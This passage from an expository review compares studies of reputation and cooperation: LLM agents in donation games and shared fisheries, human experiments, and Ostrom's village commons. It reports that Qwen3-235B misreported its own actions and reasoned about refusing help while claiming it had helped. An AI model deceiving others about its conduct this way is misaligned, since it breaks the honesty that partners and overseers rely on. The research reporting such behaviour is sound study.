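| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
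| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Most of the models cooperated only when a good reputation could benefit them, but GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick often cooperated even when it couldn't.

The researchers also varied the discount factor in the prompt. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the factor is at least 0.2. At 0.1, DeepSeek in thinking mode never helped and o4-mini helped 1 percent of the time. At 0.5, DeepSeek helped 80 percent of the time and o4-mini 97 percent, a change that simple habit can't explain. But Kimi K2 still helped 52 percent of the time at 0.1, and GPT-4o Mini always did.

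One weakness is that the gossip condition changed the wording as well as the information. Donors in that condition also read a notice that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them, visible to all future agents. A useful control would keep the notice but shuffle the messages so that they described the wrong agents.

### What written gossip adds

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Across the eight models, donors helped an average of 86 percent of the time with written gossip and 77 percent with the digit when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval. Without that explanation, the average was 43 percent, and o4-mini's rate fell from 98 to 20 percent.

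The labels "good" and "bad" meant nothing at first to the reinforcement learners described earlier, whereas language models already associate praise with good conduct and criticism with bad conduct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation they observed may partly depend on assumptions about reputation that the models acquired in training.

Having recipients write the reviews creates another problem. If Carl refuses to help Ben because Ben is a known defector, Ben writes Carl's review. In the strategy that Zhu and colleagues use to prove that gossip can sustain cooperation, recipients truthfully report every refusal as a defection, and an agent with one such report never receives help again. Carl would do better to help Ben and protect his own reputation. Image scoring has the same flaw. Agents could avoid it by ignoring bad reviews from anyone already in bad standing, which amounts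 to simple standing.

The experiments tested this only in part. When the researchers added an agent that always defected, they kept it silent, so it could not criticize those that refused it. In a harder test, two persistent defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two defectors, because the regular agents compared the public messages with their own experience. All agents kept the same names throughout, but deployed agents might change theirs.

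Some models lied when donors could report on their own conduct. Qwen3-235B never helped in this version and reported its action truthfully only 36 percent of the time. In one case it reasoned that it could refuse to help, claim that it had helped, and leave future partners unsure whom to believe. DeepSeek in thinking mode always helped and reported truthfully.

### Plain records in a mixed population

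*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each agent to maximize its own points.

The agents played four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

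The researchers compared several ways of supporting cooperation. The scores below are the agents' average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what they earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 59 |
| New partners each round, with a record of what they did | 32 |
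| New partners each round, with a record that also covers their past partners | 23 |
| A mediator that players can ask to choose for them | 70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80 |

Records helped, but only about half as much as meeting the same partners again. The fuller records did slightly worse than the simple ones, but the 9-point difference is within the margins of error (10 and 14 points).

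The agents' responses help explain the low scores. Agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the last round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of decisions under the reputation systems, but did not mention reciprocity.

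Some results are hard to explain if the agents weigh the future. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation systems worked better when another round was less likely, even though a good record is then less useful. They also worked better when the record covered fewer rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly.

*CoopEval* also simulates what happens if users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Repeated play then reaches 99 on the same scale. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because partners change every round, which leaves no fixed match-ups. Their finding that competition between models strengthens cooperation therefore does not cover reputation systems.

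### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that all favor cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' version:

| | *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | *CoopEval* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Nine copies of one model | A mixture of six models |
| Benefit divided by cost | 5 | 2 (in the prisoner's dilemma) |
| Weight on the next round | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Record | Written judgments of all past encounters | Actions from the last three rounds |
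| Comparison group | Many rounds without gossip | A single round |

Payoffs alone can greatly change the share of partners that must act on records for helping to be worthwhile. If a share *x* of partners act on records and the rest treat everyone alike, the earlier formula implies that an agent that always helps does better than one that never helps only if *x* is above *c*/(γ*b*). This threshold is about 20 percent in Zhu and colleagues' game and 62.5 percent in the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma. In a mixed population, a couple of models that ignore records could be enough to make a good reputation not worth earning.

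Copies of one model also tend to interpret a message in the same way. If one copy decides to help only well-reviewed partners, the others probably will too. An agent in *CoopEval*, by contrast, has to guess how five other kinds of player will read its record.

Neither study varied the mixture of models or the size of the benefit separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Running Zhu and colleagues' gossip game with a mixed population would be a good first test. *CoopEval* would also benefit from a control in which strangers meet for many rounds without records, because its single-round baseline doesn't separate the effect of the record from the effect of playing more rounds.

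### Reading a score and protecting one

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how five small open models respond to a partner's record and how much they protect their own. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think), and two were ordinary instruction-following models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

Each trial was one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The model saw the stranger's score, from −5 to +5, and the recent actions behind it. In half the trials, the prompt also said that the model's choice would go on its public record, which future opponents would see. In the other half, the prompt said the choice was anonymous.

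| | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with partners scoring +3 to +5, compared with −3 to −5 | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |

The models responded much more to a partner's reputation than to how their choices would affect their own. In a single anonymous round, defecting earns more whatever the partner's score, so their preference for reputable partners must come from training or from the wording of the prompt, which asked for "choices that seem reasonable to you".

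That preference could still be useful, because it makes many language models behave somewhat like the fixed discriminators that researchers had to add to groups of reinforcement learners. But a highly trusted partner is also tempting to exploit. When the reasoning models chose anonymously, they sometimes defected more often against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4.

The results also suggest that the notice in Zhu and colleagues' prompts might matter much less than gossip. Telling reasoning models that others would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points here, while gossip added 69 to 100 points for the reasoning models in the donation game. The comparison is rough because the models and games differ.

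Jung and colleagues also added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. In 30-round games, the reminder widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous opponents and its cooperation with exploitative ones from 53 to 80 points. In their conclusion, they describe the reminder as being about future reputations, but it mentioned only the total score, and they tested it in repeated games rather than in the trials with reputation scores.

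### Strategies passed between generations

Language models can also adapt without further training if they read about strategies that worked before. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents each write a short strategy and then play 12 rounds of a donation game. Recipients got twice what donors gave up. The six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them in the next game. This continued for ten generations.

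Before giving, a donor saw how much the recipient had given away in the previous round, as a share of the recipient's resources. The donor also saw how much the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

Average wealth rose over the generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Even the Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away between 50 and 54 percent of their resources on average in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, much as the donation games with reinforcement learners had a tipping point, but five runs are too few to be sure.

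Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation is not an equilibrium because the game ends after a fixed number of rounds. But the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, so they could not reason backward from the last one, which weakens the objection somewhat. They still had another reason not to give, because according to the prompt only the best-performing half would survive, and giving up 1 unit made a potential rival 2 units richer.

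When donors could see only one step back instead of three, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer grew with Gemini. Information about a partner's partners seems to have helped here, although it did not help in *CoopEval*. The amount of information may explain the difference. Vallinder and Hughes showed donors at most three gifts because the models they tried could not use a full history. The models may also judge conduct too simply to benefit from more detail, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do in the earlier three-player game.

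A separate version let donors spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents became richer on average, though they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer. Vallinder and Hughes did not test a group in which donors saw nothing about recipients, so they could not measure how much of the cooperation depended on reputation.

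### Shared fisheries with public catches

The lake example comes from GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues. Its agents share a lake, a pasture where each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month, or a river that their factories pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) notes that the arithmetic is the same in all three.

In GovSim, agents choose their harvests privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it before the next month. The agents therefore have a public record of conduct by default, yet most groups of 2024 models destroyed the resource. *AgentCity* (2026) puts the highest survival rate at under 54 percent.

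GovSim gives its agents few ways to act on the record. They can complain about an over-fisher or change their own catch, but they cannot exclude anyone or withhold help in other dealings. The outcome also depends on the task's framing. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o Mini failed in the standard fishery but succeeded when agents had to remove a harmful resource rather than share a valuable one.

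Later projects let agents respond more strongly to what they learn about each other. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) presents RepuNet, in which agents form opinions of each other from their own encounters and from gossip, then change whom they are connected to. The paper reports that this prevents cooperation from collapsing. Zhu and colleagues point out that some of RepuNet's agents were altruistic from the start, so its success doesn't show that reputation can make a selfish population cooperate.

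*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) lets ten agents punish those who harvest too much. The researchers chose growth rates and penalties close to the point where the resource collapses, so that the rules would make a visible difference. The rules would probably have smaller effects if the resource were safer or certain to collapse anyway.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents govern a GovSim commons with their own rules. How long groups lasted still varied greatly by model. In one game, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average, while those running on Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8.

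*AgentCity* proposes linking the commons to other work. Its agents would alternate between harvesting and joint tasks, so those that over-harvest could lose reputation and income elsewhere. This resembles the link to mutual aid in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. Because newer models might do better without any new rules, the researchers will compare results only within their own experiment, not with GovSim, if more than 60 percent of the control groups keep the resource alive.

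## Experiments with people

People, unlike learning agents, usually know from the start that a good reputation is useful. Experiments with human groups can therefore test whether a record of each person's behavior protects a shared resource when others are likely to respond to that record. But people also care how they look to others, so it is hard to know why they cooperate when they are being watched.

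### Alternating a shared pool with rounds of helping

In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had 114 first-year students in Hamburg play two games in groups of six. The experiment tested the link between a collective project and mutual aid that Panchanathan and Boyd later modeled.

In the public goods game, each player chose whether to put 2.50 German marks into a pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally among all six players, so a contributor got back only 0.83 marks from their own contribution and lost 1.67. In the helping game, a donor could give up 2.50 marks so that another player received 4. Before the donor decided, a screen showed everyone what the recipient had done in both games. Players used made-up names, and nobody could return a favor directly.

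Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight rounds of the public goods game and then eight rounds of the helping game.

In the alternating groups, contributions to the pool started high and did not decline significantly. In the other groups, they fell over the first eight rounds, and cooperation recovered as soon as the helping rounds began. The abstract describes a drop to zero when players expect no helping rounds, but the scale of the paper's graph starts at 35 percent, so the fall was probably smaller. Donors in the alternating groups were significantly more likely to refuse to help players who had just refused to contribute.

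Contributing lowers a player's earnings by 1.67 marks, and receiving help raises them by 4. Contributing therefore pays off within one round of helping if refusing would make the player at least 42 percentage points more likely to be denied help. A smaller increase is enough if later donors also hold the refusal against the player.

All the groups finished with four more rounds of the public goods game. The researchers told ten groups that no more helping rounds would follow, and their contributions declined. Contributions did not decline in the nine groups that heard no announcement. All the groups still saw everyone's choices on the screen, so the announcement only removed the chance that a good record would bring help later. Much of the cooperation must therefore have depended on that chance.

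The same link can also work in groups larger than six. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) maintained cooperation in a large public goods game by also having participants play a pairwise game with their neighbors, who could see what they had contributed.

### Reputation and punishment together

A donor saves money by refusing to help a free rider, so players who can refuse may not need costly punishment. Manfred Milinski and the economist Bettina Rockenbach tested this with students in Erfurt, who played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of eight. Before each round, players chose between two versions of the game. Both let them build a reputation, and one also let them pay to punish others. In a second experiment, players chose between a version with only punishment and a version with neither punishment nor reputation building.

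At first, about 70 percent of players chose the version of the game without punishment, according to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006). Over time, more and more moved to the version that combined punishment with reputation. Players there contributed more than in any other version and spent two-thirds less on punishment than players in the version where punishment was the only option. They punished free riders rarely, but more harshly.

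Sigmund's 2007 review, *Punish or perish?*, notes that the remaining punishment was also more focused on free riders. Players seem to have responded to most free riding by withholding help and kept fines for the worst cases. Agents in Harvest have no mild response like withholding help.

### Gossip that competes with direct observation

In these experiments, everyone could see an accurate record, but in 2007 Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues studied what happens when people rely on each other's comments. They had 126 students in 14 groups of nine play a helping game, in which a donor could give up 1.25 euros so that the recipient got 2. In some rounds, donors saw six of the recipient's past decisions, and in others only a comment of up to 50 characters by another player who had seen those decisions.

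The comments were generally honest, and players got more positive ones the more often they had helped. But the comments were much less useful to donors than the decisions themselves. The table shows how often donors helped, based on trend lines fitted to the results.

| Recipient's last six decisions | Donors see the decisions | Donors see only a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Never helped | 27% | 48% |
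| Always helped | 79% | 60% |

With direct observation, a perfect record raised a player's chance of getting help by 52 percentage points. With comments, the increase was only 12 points, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that readers often misjudged how positive a comment was meant to be. Writers' ratings of their comments explained only about 10 percent of the variation in readers' ratings.

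Gossip also influenced donors when they knew it added no new facts. The researchers showed donors all six decisions with a comment that supposedly described those decisions but that the researchers had written in advance. Donors helped 75 percent of the time when the comment was positive, 62 percent when there was no comment and 50 percent when it was negative. A further comment on whether the gossip's author was a good or bad person to deal with had no significant effect.

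A designer therefore can't assume that an accurate record will correct misleading gossip, even if people see both at once. Gossipers' motives matter too. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports that gossip supports cooperation only if people gossip to benefit others.

### A public sign-up sheet

Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, studied cooperation outside the laboratory. They worked with a Californian electric utility that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners when demand was unusually high. Each volunteer put up with some discomfort to make blackouts less likely for everyone.

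The researchers invited residents of 15 homeowners' associations to join a program by signing a sheet in a shared area, usually near the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and apartment number, and others asked only for a code that neighbors could not link to a resident. The main comparison covered 1,408 residents. Another 1,005 received letters that did not describe the program as a benefit to the public.

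| Residents | Signed up with a code | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| All in the main comparison | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses or individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Letters without the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Asking for names nearly tripled participation, though more than nine in ten residents still did not sign up. The utility's usual $25 payment raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that the utility would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of names, assuming the effect of a payment is proportional to its size.

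The differences between residents fit the theory, because owners expect to deal with the same neighbors for years and people in apartment buildings meet their neighbors more often. But the sheets in apartment buildings were also easier to see, and owners and renters differ in many other ways. Controlling for additional factors, such as ethnicity and past electricity use, did not weaken the results.

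The evidence from the last row is less convincing. Yoeli and colleagues interpret it as a sign that names matter mainly when people think of signing up as a contribution to the public good. But the effect of names was smaller with the plainer letter because more people signed up anonymously, while the share who signed up by name was about the same with either letter (8.8 and 8.6 percent). The difference between the two effects was also not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

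A tripling is probably unusual. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a combined analysis of many earlier experiments, finds that being observed has a small positive effect on average, though the size of the effect depends on the circumstances.

### When disclosure leads people to take more

Contributing to a pool or signing a sheet is a visible good deed. But in common-pool games, where people decide how much to take, disclosing each person's choices has sometimes reduced cooperation.

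One such experiment took place in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi. *Public disclosure of players’ conduct and Common Resources Harvesting* reports that cooperation became steadily lower in groups that disclosed individual conduct than in anonymous groups. The main reason was that players who had taken less than average responded by taking more, especially when they could see what individuals had earned. Those who had taken more than average cut back, but not by enough to make up for it.

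Suppose three of five fishers took less than average last month and two took more. If each of the three now takes 2 tons more and each of the two takes 1 ton less, everyone moves closer to the average, but the total catch rises by 4 tons, leaving fewer fish in the lake.

*Subject-specific performance information can worsen the tragedy of the commons* (Villena and Zecchetto, 2011) compares two versions of a common-pool game. In one, players learned their own payoff and the group's total extraction effort. In the other, they also learned each person's effort and payoff, and this could make over-extraction worse. A list of payoffs may encourage greed because the people who take the most are usually at the top. In the first month of the lake example, the greedy fisher lands 20 tons and everyone else lands 10, so a record of the catches would also show the others that over-fishing brings a larger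 catch.

The Kibera players could see who had taken too much but had no way to punish them. Their only response was to take more themselves, which hurt everybody. The results support Elinor Ostrom's hypothesis that disclosure makes a commons harder to manage if users cannot punish one another.

Groups do better when they can respond to individuals. *Ostracism and Common Pool Resource Management in a Developing Country* describes a fishing game with young fishers in Ghana, who could exclude a member if at least half the group voted for it. Although excluding someone also left the remaining members worse off, players were keen to exclude those who over-fished, and over-fishing fell significantly compared with groups that could not vote.

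Being able to respond to others' behavior doesn't sustain cooperation if people don't use that ability. Yoeli and colleagues describe an experiment that linked a public goods game to pairwise prisoner's dilemmas, much as Milinski's team had linked theirs to helping. American students contributed a great deal. When some of the same researchers repeated the experiment in Romania, contributions did not improve, because students there did not penalize those who failed to contribute.

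Disclosure can also work without formal sanctions. In a public goods experiment in two fishing communities on Colombian islands, revealing the choices of randomly selected people raised contributions more than the threat of official penalties did. The players were neighbors who would keep meeting after the game, so they may have had more reason to feel ashamed or worry about their standing.

### An allocator that adjusts people's shares

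In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had a central allocator, rather than the players, respond to how players behaved. They used the game mentioned earlier, in which players receive shares of a common pool and choose how much to return. Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units, and whatever they return grows by 40 percent.

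If the allocator gives each player 50 units, the pool refills as long as each returns about 36. Each player then keeps about 14 every round until the game ends. A player who keeps all 50 gets more that round but leaves the pool about 50 short.

The team trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to train an allocator to maximize the total these virtual players kept. They tested it on real people against three fixed rules, with 40 groups for each. One rule gave everyone equal shares, another gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and a third mixed the two equally.

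| Allocation rule | Pool lasted all 40 rounds | Pool lasted and all four players were still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | 65% | about 36% |

The proportional rule sustained many pools, but it did so by excluding players. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on, the same trap as in Oin and colleagues' network simulation. The trained allocator also excluded people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Players under the trained allocator kept about 150 percent more in total than those under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal.

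The allocator had a memory of the whole game, but it seems to have relied less on past conduct than the proportional rule did. It was more likely to give to players who tended to replenish the pool, and it was harsher on everyone else when the pool was low. As the pool filled, it shared more equally. The strongest statistical link was between an offer and what the player returned in the same round, not the round before. Koster and colleagues conclude that the allocator coaxed people into returning more by making generous offers. But some of the link between offers and returns is automatic, because a player who receives nothing can't return anything.

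They also designed a simpler rule that uses only the size of the pool and each player's last return. If *R* is the size of the pool, *cᵢ* is what player *i* returned in the last round and *C* is what all four returned, the player's share is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *cᵢ*/*C*, where *w* = (*R*/200)²².

When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets 50 units, whatever they did before. When the pool holds 180 units, *w* is about 0.1, so a player who returned nothing gets about 4 units. The rule therefore excludes free riders almost completely until the pool has nearly recovered, then gives them enough to take part properly again.

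In a second experiment, players under this rule kept about as much as those under the trained allocator, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained allocator, but they still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. A record of a single round was therefore almost as useful as a memory of the whole game, as long as the allocator also took the pool into account.

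Both allocators are closer to payment schemes than to reputation systems in the strict sense, because players could see each other's returns but only the allocator could adjust anyone's share in response.

### Strategy, shame and concern for others

People have several motives for protecting a reputation, but a self-interested program can have only the motive of gaining rewards later. The decline in contributions after the announcement in Milinski's experiment shows that this motive is strong in people too. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, similarly found that people play a public goods game differently depending on whether players in another game will know what they chose.

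But people also cooperate when it loses them money. In Sommerfeld's game, a perfect record raised a player's chance of getting help by 52 percentage points. Help was worth 2 euros, so the record earned the player an extra 1.03 euros on average each time they could receive help, but helping someone cost 1.25 euros. If players were recipients as often as donors, those who never helped would have earned slightly more than those who always did. Yet players helped about two-thirds of the time when they could see each other's records. Some may have overestimated how much a good record was worth, but a program that learned from its earnings would eventually have stopped helping.

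Milinski's team found a larger gap when 72 students could also give money to UNICEF in front of their group. Players who gave received more help from the others, but each mark they donated brought back only 0.33 marks. Donors also got more votes in a mock student election, so a wish for status may explain some of the giving.

Shame and pride can affect people even when a good record earns them no money. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues told some groups of six students from the same class that the two least generous players would be revealed, and told other groups that the two most generous would be. Contributions were about 50 percent higher in both cases than when everyone stayed anonymous. The classmates might still have expected consequences outside the laboratory. That is harder to argue for an experiment by Todd Rogers and colleagues with about 770,000 American voters. Some of them received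 a letter encouraging them to vote, with an added line saying that someone might call after the election to ask about their experience. The caller would have been a stranger with no power to reward or punish them, yet the added line increased turnout by more than a typical letter does by itself.

Yoeli and colleagues leave open whether the residents in their study consciously considered what the neighbors would think. People may have learned to feel better about helping when others are watching, without working out the benefits each time. Their concern for reputation would then work partly like a reputation bonus, as it may have for the people who played Clean Up in the experiment Hughes and colleagues analyzed.

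People also treat others differently than selfish programs do. In public goods experiments that Sigmund reviews, players paid to punish free riders even when they knew they would never meet them again, which a selfish agent would not have done. Contributions rose to almost 100 percent over several rounds, although the punishers could not benefit from the increase they caused.

A willingness to treat free riders worse may matter more than shame or pride for software that has to share a resource. Many people in the experiments did this from the start, often at their own expense, but a group of only selfish programs would need some other incentive to begin.

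## Village commons and merchant networks

The players in these experiments shared a pool for a few dozen rounds at most. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examined communities that had shared pastures, forests and canals for centuries. In the lasting ones, neighbors farmed the same plots year after year, expected their children to inherit them and valued a name for reliability, so a good record should have been worth a lot. Yet Ostrom concluded that reputation and shared norms were not enough by themselves, because all of these communities also put effort into watching people and penalizing them. (The argument is stronger for penalties than for watching, since a reputation system needs observers too.)

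### Taking turns with water in Valencia

The land around Valencia, in eastern Spain, gets little rain. In 1435, irrigators on two canals there drew up formal rules for sharing the water. When the river is low, as it usually is, the farms along a canal take water in a fixed order, generally from the top of the canal to the bottom. When their turn comes, farmers may take as much water as their crops need but may not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round.

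Farmers on an irrigation canal take turns drawing water, so the next in line waits beside the canal and can see whether the neighbor upstream is cheating. Farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals. Each canal is managed by an elected official, the syndic, who must also farm land that it waters. Syndics who divide the water unfairly can lose both their jobs and the respect of the other farmers.

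News of a breach spreads quickly. Every Thursday morning, the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside Valencia's cathedral, with many onlookers and no lawyers. They question the people involved and decide the case at once, although the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. The court then sets fines and damages under that canal's rules.

Fines in Castellón, which had a similar system, were a few pennies at most. Surviving records list 441 fines there in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Farmers made about a third of the accusations themselves, and the accuser kept a third of the fine.

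Stolen water could sometimes save a whole season's crop, so a fine of a few pennies can't have deterred many thefts. But Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators had roughly 25 chances each to steal water in a year, and the books record only about 200 thefts, fewer than one for every 100 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 percent. We can't tell from the books how much of this restraint came from fear of a bad reputation and how much from the presence of the neighbor at the gate.

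### Rules that make watching cheap

Watching others takes time, and in earlier models exclusion failed when monitoring was too burdensome. Some of Ostrom's communities avoided this problem by choosing rules that people could enforce while going about their own work.

In Alanya, a Turkish fishing town, about 100 fishers draw lots for named fishing sites each September and then move to the next site every day. Anyone who goes to a better site out of turn will find its assigned user already there or on the way. The fishers settle their few disputes in the local coffeehouse.

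Since 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel has barred villagers from sending more cows to its mountain pastures in summer than they can feed over the winter. Herders count each family's cows on arrival to determine its share of the cheese at the end of the season, so a family that hid a cow would lose the cheese that went with it. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the money.

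### Why penalties start small

Many Japanese villages hired "detectives" to patrol their common forests and meadows on horseback. Anyone there before the official opening day was obviously breaking the rules. For an occasional offense, the detective might demand some cash or sake and keep it. The village also confiscated the harvest and made offenders pay to get their tools and horses back. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offense, and the worst offenders could face ostracism or banishment.

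Ostrom calls such penalties graduated sanctions, and they let a community take account of circumstances. For example, one detective found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles in a closed forest. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

Ostrom argues that people will follow the rules if they believe most others do too. A small fine reassures everyone that cheats get caught, without making an enemy of somebody who is usually honest. People can also tolerate a temporary lapse. During the 1930s depression, almost everyone in one Japanese village stole from the commons. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathized and expected the trouble to pass, and the commons survived. Under the contagion strategy described earlier, where each defection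 sets off more, cooperation would have collapsed.

Penalties can rise for repeat offenders only if somebody remembers the earlier offenses. If honest irrigators each take 25 turns a year and accidentally break a rule on 1 percent of them, and the guards always notice, about 22 percent will be fined at least once that year, but fewer than 3 percent will be fined twice or more. A habitual thief whom the guards catch on 10 percent of turns has a 73 percent chance of at least two fines. A community that keeps a record can therefore be lenient with first offenses and save harsh penalties for people who are probably cheating on purpose. In Castellón, two-thirds of those fined in a given year did not appear in the book of fines again.

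### The design principles and later tests

Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting institutions shared. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, split three of them in two and looked for the resulting eleven conditions in 77 cases from later research. The table shows how many communities managed their resource successfully with and without each condition. The totals differ because many case studies left out some details. The second column compares the conditions with what a reputation system can provide.

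| Condition | Does a reputation system provide it? | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | No | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | No | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | No | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | No | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | No | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
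| Monitors check on users and the resource | Partly: it records conduct | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Only if users run it | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | Partly: it remembers past offenses | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap local ways to settle disputes | No | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects users' right to organize | No | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
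| Smaller groups work within larger ones | No | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with a higher success rate, but ten of the failures had monitors and seven had graduated sanctions. Whom the monitors answer to seems to matter more than whether there are any. In one Nepalese forest, villagers paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and over-cutting became a problem.

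These are correlations, so they may overstate each condition's effect. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 forests in India in which guarded forests were in worse condition, probably because villages hired guards after the forests had begun to decline. They also cite an objection from research in Zimbabwe, where villagers preferred negotiating a consensus to using formal sanctions.

The conditions also tend to occur together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases and counted a case as a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had no serious problems with conflict or trust. Successful cases had 8.7 of the eleven conditions on average, and failures had 4.3. They argue that any single condition reveals very little, and that success depends on combinations. The most useful combination varied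 with the resource. Limits on who may take part were important where the resource moves, as tuna do, while monitoring was more important for forests and irrigation systems.

Randomized trials, which provide better evidence about cause and effect, have tested community monitoring across 400 communities in six countries. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a brief from a network of political scientists, reports that monitoring significantly reduced use of the shared resources. But communities have to be willing to do it. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that 80 communities were offered a monitoring program and few took it up. Uptake was especially low where people found it hard to coordinate.

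### Good conduct in a failing fishery

In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, everyone could see what everyone else did, and people followed the rules, but fishing still became unprofitable for many. Crews fished with half-mile-long nets that each cost about three times a household's annual income. The beach had room for only two nets at once, so crews used the nets in a fixed order. An anthropologist who spent two years in the village never saw a dispute about the order, although the village was otherwise violent.

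Twenty or thirty nets would have been enough, but by the mid-1960s there were 108. In 1971, the average net went into the water only seven times. Fishers could cause this waste without breaking the turn-taking rules, so a record of who had kept to their turn would not have revealed it.

When local politicians got 24 extra nets registered, the fishers agreed to keep the newcomers out by restarting the sequence just before the new nets' turn. This worked twice. On the third attempt, a fight broke out at sea. The government overruled the fishers, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

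Port Lameron Harbour in Canada had a more typical reputation mechanism. When a fisher broke a local rule, another complained over the radio, and other listeners joined in. The offender apologized. But there was also an implied threat to cut the offender's gear, so the apology is weak evidence that shame alone was enough. Ostrom considered this arrangement fragile because the Canadian government did not recognize the fishers' rules.

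### News of cheating agents

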